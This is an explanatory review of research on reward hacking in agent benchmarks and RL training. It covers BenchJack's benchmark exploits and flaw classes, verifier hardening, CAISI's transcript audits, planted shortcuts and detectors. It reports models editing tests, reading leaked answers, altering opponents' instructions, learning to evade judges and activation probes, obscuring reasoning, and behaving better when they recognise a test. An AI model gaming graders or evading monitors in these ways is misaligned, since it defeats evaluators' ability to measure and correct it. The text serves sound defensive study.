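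| Method | F1 with no hidden influence | F1 with the hidden process affecting both |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised actions | 0.934 | 0.949 |
| Working out the action | 0.870 | 0.733 |
| Shared information | 0.919 | 0.403 |

With the hidden process active, the shared-information method wrongly selected an average of 8.5 of the 12 added variables, even though the researchers had given it the true number of controllable variables.

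Randomising the actions rules out common causes, but a test can still miss real influences. On a simulated hopping robot, Liu and colleagues' method found only 75% of the controllable variables. In another experiment, they added six variables whose average level responded to the actions but whose step-to-step changes did not. The original test found almost none of these, while a version that also compared average levels found them all. A variable that responds equally to both of the policies being compared will also show no difference, so the choice of comparison policy matters, as the choice of a "no action" baseline does for recommenders.

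The paper's statistical correction limits the proportion of selected variables that are uncontrollable. This suits faster learning, where wrongly including a variable can hurt performance. On one task, a rival method included two uncontrollable variables among the six it selected, and the agent scored 28, compared with 929 using the paper's method. For an auditor, missing a variable is worse than raising a false alarm, because an agent could exploit the missed variable, while a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary investigation. It would therefore make sense to accept more false alarms in an audit.

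Random actions can also miss a specific sequence. In the five-action example, 80 random episodes would have only about a 7.5% chance of including it.

### Exploring towards hard-to-reach states

In 2018, Dietterich and colleagues left open the question of how best to explore. Efroni and colleagues answer it for their narrower setting with an algorithm called ExoRL. ExoRL builds a "policy cover", a small collection of policies that together reach every controllable state with nearly the highest possible probability. It builds the cover one step at a time, using the policies for earlier steps to reach the states from which it explores next.

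This would greatly help with the five-action sequence if the state recorded the agent's progress. The algorithm could learn which first action made progress, repeat it, and then try all four actions at the second step. Finding the whole sequence this way would take 4 × 5 = 20 comparisons instead of a search through 1,024 sequences, so 600 episodes would be enough to repeat each comparison 30 times. If nothing observable changed until the sequence was complete, the algorithm would have no intermediate states to aim for and would lose this advantage.

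Some states are hard to reach even with the best policy. For each controllable state that can be reached at all, consider the probability that the best policy for reaching it does so, and let η be the lowest of these probabilities. The amount of data that guarantees success grows with 1/η². If the best policy for some state reaches it only once in a thousand episodes, 1/η² is at least a million.

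ExoRL finds a set of factors that are controllable with high probability and that are enough for exploration. It does not classify every factor, so the agent might still be able to influence a factor outside this set. The algorithm needs a finite list of values for each factor and an upper limit on the number of controllable factors. Both are reasonable for a small gridworld but hard to provide for a computer on which an agent can write any file.

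An auditor who finds no influence on the variable should report which policies produced the data, how many episodes it covers and how small an effect the test could have detected. The auditor should also repeat the test before a more capable agent trains on the same objective.

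## Searching for exploits before training and watching for them during it

A test on recorded data can detect an influence only if the recorded actions happened to use it. To learn what a strong optimiser would find, an auditor can tell a capable agent to get the highest score it can without doing the task. If the agent succeeds, the auditor can repair the environment before anyone trains in it.

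### An agent that attacks benchmarks

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces an auditor of this kind called BenchJack, which directs a coding agent through a benchmark's code in three stages. First, the agent maps how the benchmark runs and scores a submission, noting each point where the scoring program handles something a tested model could change. It then checks those points for known kinds of flaw. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it and revises it to get the highest score possible.

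The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and use only the information and actions available to a tested model. Otherwise a high score would prove nothing, because anyone who controls the computer can record any score.

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, covering software engineering, web browsing, desktop computing and other work. On nine of them, its exploits achieved near-perfect scores without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, which mixes several kinds of task, and where the exploit worked on all the tasks in one group.

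BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws, most of which affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. A single flaw that affects every task can do more damage than dozens that affect one task each, so the number of flaws is a poor guide to how exposed a benchmark is.

### Which assumptions the flaws break

Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes by security cause and turn these into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. Most of the classes fit under influence, leakage or misdescription, though the paper doesn't separate the three.

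| Flaw class | What the designer took as given | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and grader share an environment | Nothing the agent changes affects the grader | Influence |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent cannot read the answers | Leakage |
| Grader runs code the agent controls | A submission cannot alter the program that scores it | Influence |
| Instructions to a model judge hidden in the work | The judge's standards do not depend on what it reads | Influence |
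| Weak text matching | Matching text means a correct answer | Misdescription |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | Passing the checks means doing the task | Misdescription |
| Trusting output the agent can affect | The reports the grader reads are accurate | Influence |
| Excessive permissions | The agent can reach only what the task needs | Influence or leakage |

In eight of the ten benchmarks, the main flaw was a false assumption that something was outside the agent's control. Usually the agent and grader shared an environment, or the grader relied on output that the agent could affect. The other two, MLE-Bench and WebArena, had both leaked answers and weak scoring.

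### Patching, then attacking again

Wang and colleagues next had a coding agent patch each benchmark against the exploit BenchJack had found. The patches stopped almost every original exploit, but BenchJack found new ones when it audited the patched benchmarks. Only four patches cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. The benchmarks that held up already had features such as strong isolation and predictable scoring. In riskier designs, such as those where the agent and grader ran in the same process, a new exploit could easily get around the patch. Patching the grader's code can't fix these designs because the grader itself has to be moved.

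The researchers selected the four benchmarks that had responded best to a single patch and repeated the cycle of attack and repair on them for three rounds. The share of hackable tasks fell from nearly all to under 10%, and BenchJack could no longer exploit WebArena or OSWorld. Because of how the four were selected, this result doesn't extend to benchmarks in general. BenchJack was also the attacker in every round, so a score of zero means only that BenchJack found no remaining exploits.

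A stronger attacker might find more exploits. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tested this by repairing environments with a weaker model and attacking them with stronger ones. They first moved grading into a separate sandbox that receives only specified files from the agent. The weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then searched for exploits, with access to the grader's code to make up for its lesser ability, and a fixer repaired the ones it found. Every repair had to pass a review, accept a stored set of honest solutions, and leave the task solvable for an agent starting from scratch.

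The table shows how Claude Opus 5, a stronger model that took no part in the repairs, performed on 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

| State of the environment | Honest attempts that passed | Attacks that succeeded, grader's code hidden | Attacks that succeeded, grader's code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Grading moved to a separate sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
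| After up to 15 rounds of repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Moving the grader more than halved the success rate of attackers who couldn't read its code, but made little difference to those who could. After all the repairs, attackers with the code still succeeded nearly two thirds of the time. Much of the protection therefore depends on the agent never seeing how its work is graded, and the designer has to check that assumption too. With the code visible, the success rate fell by 19.3 points in the first two rounds but by only 3.9 in the last five.

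Repairs can go too far, since a grader that rejects everything can't be exploited but also rejects honest work. When Zeng and colleagues dropped the three checks on repairs, the success rate of attacks with the code visible fell to 57.5%, but the pass rate for honest attempts also fell, to 71.2%. Collecting up to 15 successful attacks and repairing the grader against them all at once also worked less well than alternating attack and repair, because each repair changes what the next attacker can use. In one software task, the repeated search defeated several successive versions of the grader. Opus 5 later beat the grader repaired all at once in all three attempts, but failed in all three against the one repaired in rounds.

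A failed attack is only weak evidence that a task is safe. Before the repairs, Opus 5 exploited 295 tasks across the study's three task sets without seeing the grader's code. After the repairs, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them. But an exploit that works one time in five will fail three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), so some of the 201 can probably still be exploited.

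The result also depends on what the attacker knows. In a separate audit that hid the graders' code, Zeng and colleagues found exploits in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. BenchJack, which could read the benchmark's code, achieved a near-perfect score on Terminal-Bench. Anyone reporting an audit should therefore state which model attacked, what it could read and how many attempts it had. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows that tricks such as padding can fool a verifier, and also proposes testing a verifier before training against it.

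### Reading what agents did

Another way to find exploits is to read records of what agents have already done. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, used AI models to search transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that intent, because either way the score no longer measures what the evaluator wanted to measure.

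CAISI found that on most benchmarks, successful cheating was relatively rare and attempts were much more common. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bugs from open-source software, o4-mini passed the tests for 5 of 498 tasks with code that would not have worked as a general fix. Several models tried to change the tests themselves, but failed because the scoring system restores the test files before grading.

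Those logs made the benchmark look safer than it was. The failed edits show only that these models hadn't found an exploit that worked. BenchJack later got a near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified with an exploit that this reset doesn't cover.

Based on this experience, CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, published in December 2025, recommends that evaluators start with "overzealous" AI reviewers that flag too much, then use human judgments to reduce the false alarms. CAISI's reviewers became more reliable once they had the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. CAISI also combines the verdicts of several models and uses their disagreements to help identify unclear rules. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a later joint paper with the UK AI Security Institute and others on building and validating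 such tools.

To prevent cheating, CAISI advises evaluators to protect the files used in scoring, remove leftover answers, add checks hidden from the agent and limit internet access. According to NIST, the evaluation company Scale AI found that performance fell by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. CAISI now runs coding evaluations offline, but in cybersecurity evaluations it lets agents install software and visit approved sites, since a human expert would need to look things up.

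Evaluators should write rules that state exactly what they mean to enforce. One of CAISI's prompts forbade models to look up any additional information about a software vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download and study the source code. The new rule permits this but forbids looking up published analyses or exploits. CAISI also recommends discarding or failing runs that break a rule, because otherwise a model gains by breaking the rule and honest models look worse by comparison.

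CAISI asks benchmark developers to publish what access an agent should have. It had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it learned of the difference only by reading their transcripts.

### Planting shortcuts that a program can detect

Planted exploits, like those in Efroni's terminal tasks, avoid the need for reviewers' judgment. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method. For each planted exploit, it defines a function h(o, a) that equals 1 if action a, taken after observation o, uses the exploit, and 0 otherwise.

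They added a mock file system to 21 text-based games. In some single-player games, the file system contained either a hidden file with the solution or source code with a bug the agent could exploit. In two-player games, it let the agent read or add to the opponent's instructions. The table gives rates for 12 models.

| Planted shortcut | Average hack rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | 12.7% | 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
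| Bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 50% (Qwen3.6 Plus) |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 60.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| Editing the opponent's instructions | 3.8% | 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The hack rate averaged 17.2% over the four shortcuts, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Each trial was a run of three games and counted as a hack if the model used a shortcut in any of them, so the rate per game would be lower.

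The overall rate includes both leakage, such as reading a solution or an opponent's instructions, and influence, which here means editing those instructions. Editing them was the rarest of the four behaviors. Seven of the 12 models never did it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for most of the average.

In further experiments with smaller groups of models, hack rates mostly rose as the games got harder, as they did in Thaman's benchmark. Forbidding hacks lowered the rate but not to zero. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost had little effect, except that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less. When models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, they often needed several games to find the shortcut. After using it once, they almost always used it again. A test that ends after one game could therefore miss hacking that would be frequent in a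 longer task.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted shortcuts in data instead of files. Their agents built models to predict a number or a label, and tried to raise the score on a public test set. In one task, each record belonged to an "entity", such as a user or device, and the target was

y = signal from the features + offset for the entity + noise.

The same entities appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could average an entity's known results and recover its offset. This raised the public score but didn't help on a hidden test with new entities. Model judges used the gap between the two scores to help decide whether an improvement was genuine.

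Across seven agents and three tasks, the judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Half the prompts explicitly warned against such shortcuts, and the rate was 54.0% with the warning and 60.2% without it. One could defend some of the runs without the warning, because those prompts asked only for a better public score and averaging by user is an ordinary statistical technique. For six of the seven agents, however, at least 88% of the clear cases contained signs that the agent had recognised the problem.

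A planted shortcut measures how often an agent takes an opportunity that the designer already knows about. It can't reveal exploits the designer has overlooked, so it complements a search for them but doesn't replace it.

### Comparing detectors

In most environments nobody has planted or labelled the exploits, so designers need detectors that work without labels. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues describe where hidden tests, file-edit checks and model judges went wrong with agents from late 2025. Their main results cover 145 hard programming problems with clear specifications. For each problem, they held out 30% of the tests, up to ten.

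Comparing results on visible and hidden tests raised false alarms and missed hacks. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, wrote six programs that passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. One was a hack, three used partial methods that didn't solve the problem in general, and two were honest attempts with a mistake. Claude Code hacked two other problems, but those programs failed visible tests too, so the comparison didn't flag them. Three more programs used partial methods and passed every visible and hidden test.

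Checking for edited files is easy and exact, but it can't catch an agent that writes the expected answers into its own program. It also raises false alarms. In five runs, Google's Gemini CLI deleted the test files after its program had passed, which the researchers attribute to a habit of tidying up. The only run in which it changed a test file before passing was a hack. That program also passed the hidden tests, so only detectors other than those tests could have caught it.

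The model judges did best, but human reviewers examined only 27 problems, mainly ones that a detector had flagged. Apart from some spot checks, the researchers assumed the rest were honest. A hack that fooled every detector would probably not appear in their figures, so the study measures the judges' false alarms better than their misses. The agents also had no reason to fool the judge, because its verdict didn't affect their score. They would have a reason if a developer used the verdict in training.

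### Safeguards in large training runs

Training gives exploits many chances to appear. Reflection, an AI company, generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks of reinforcement learning for its open-weight model Beam. At that scale, an exploit that turns up once in 100,000 attempts would turn up 1,000 times, and each rewarded use would make the model more likely to use it again.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes several safeguards. The company graded work in a separate environment and removed later fixes from the projects' histories, which removes opportunities to cheat. A judge model set the reward to zero when it detected hacking. Using a judge leaves any remaining opportunities in place and discourages cheating only as long as the judge recognises the hack. The company also analysed recorded attempts to look for problems.

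*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports a similar combination for another open-weight model. The developers added examples of good conduct before reinforcement learning because early versions had tended to hack. They also removed build logs, grader output and compiled files that could reveal a solution. They attacked their own environments and audited attempts throughout training. The attacks found many exploits that had not appeared in training and that the clean-up had missed. These measures may not have removed the model's tendency to look for answers, since MiMo V2.6 Flash, from the same series, still looked for leaked answers in Gui's test.

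### When the monitor sets the reward

As METR warned, penalising detected hacks can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor can't detect. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) examines when this happens. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on coding problems where it could gain reward by overwriting the tests. They used two monitors, a judge model that read the program and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads Qwen3-4B's internal activity. When either monitor detected a hack, they reduced the model's reward.

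Some arithmetic shows what a penalty has to achieve. Passing the tests earned 3 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and the standard penalty was 3. Suppose the monitor is right 90% of the time. A hack always passes the tests, so it earns on average

3.5 − 0.9(3) = 0.8.

An honest attempt passes with probability s and sometimes suffers a false alarm, so it earns

3s + 0.5 − 0.1(3) = 3s + 0.2.

Honest work earns 1.25 at a success rate of 35%, which makes it the better choice, but at 20%, roughly where the model started, it earns 0.8, the same as hacking after the penalty. This helps explain why easier problems reduced hacking. All ten training runs on the hard problems without a monitor ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set.

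The calculation assumes that the monitor's mistakes are random. Wong and colleagues simulated such monitors by flipping correct labels at random, and even one that was right only 70% of the time did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A real monitor makes the same mistakes repeatedly, so a model can learn which hacks the monitor misses.

With the judge in place, more of the model's hacks came with reassuring text. Explanations followed the code in 29% of them, up from 5% without a monitor, and labelled printouts of test results rose from 5% to 21%. In the runs where the researchers compared judges, the accuracy of the one used in training fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which the model had never trained against, fell by between 30% and 34%, so replacing the judge afterwards would not have restored a reliable check.

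When trained against the probe, the model first found hacks that the probe already missed. Later, its internal activity shifted so that the probe scored hacks as more innocent. The reward gave the model no information about how the probe worked, but it depended on the model's internal activity, so training could change that activity. The probe's designers had assumed that the activity's meaning was fixed.

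A weak penalty didn't stop the hacking, while a strong one made satisfying the monitor the main way to earn reward. At the strongest setting, where the penalty also grew as the monitor rated an attempt more suspicious, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Dropping suspicious attempts from training, instead of penalising them, stopped the model from shifting its activity to evade the probe, though it could still use hacks that the probe had misclassified from the start. Dropping attempts gave no benefit with judges.

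More capable judges held up better during training, even though all the judges had scored about the same beforehand. Wong and colleagues tested an improved judge and an improved probe. Both used a more sensitive threshold and easier problems; the first also used a stronger judge, and the second dropped flagged attempts. In a medical chatbot that could gain reward by agreeing with patients' mistaken diagnoses, both cut this behaviour by more than 22 points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. On a task that rewarded biographies for containing many facts, the improved judge cut the fabrication rate by 86 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. These results come from one small model that didn't reason before answering, and the researchers caution that monitoring is no substitute for careful environment design.

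Larger models usually write out their reasoning, and monitors often rely on it. Wong and colleagues cite 2025 work by Baker and others, who found that penalising hacks detected in this reasoning can fail to stop the hacking and lead the model to obscure its reasoning. Anyone counting hacks in the reasoning would then overestimate the improvement.

A model's written reasoning is useful evidence as long as nothing rewards the model for changing it. Penalizing the reasoning can train the model to change what it writes without changing what it does, so a developer who uses one monitor in training should keep another whose results never affect the reward. Even that second monitor may weaken, as the judges in Wong and colleagues' experiment did.

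### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. METR raised this possibility about o3. Suppose a model cheats on 30% of ordinary tasks but only 6% of those it recognises as tests. A benchmark it recognised would then show only one fifth of its ordinary cheating rate.

Planted shortcuts and transcript reviews measure how a model behaves, so a model that behaves better under test will make the environment look safer than it is. In a search like BenchJack's, the agent's task is to find exploits, and a working exploit proves that the route exists whether or not the agent detected the test. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the environment is safe, because the agent may have missed an exploit or withheld one.
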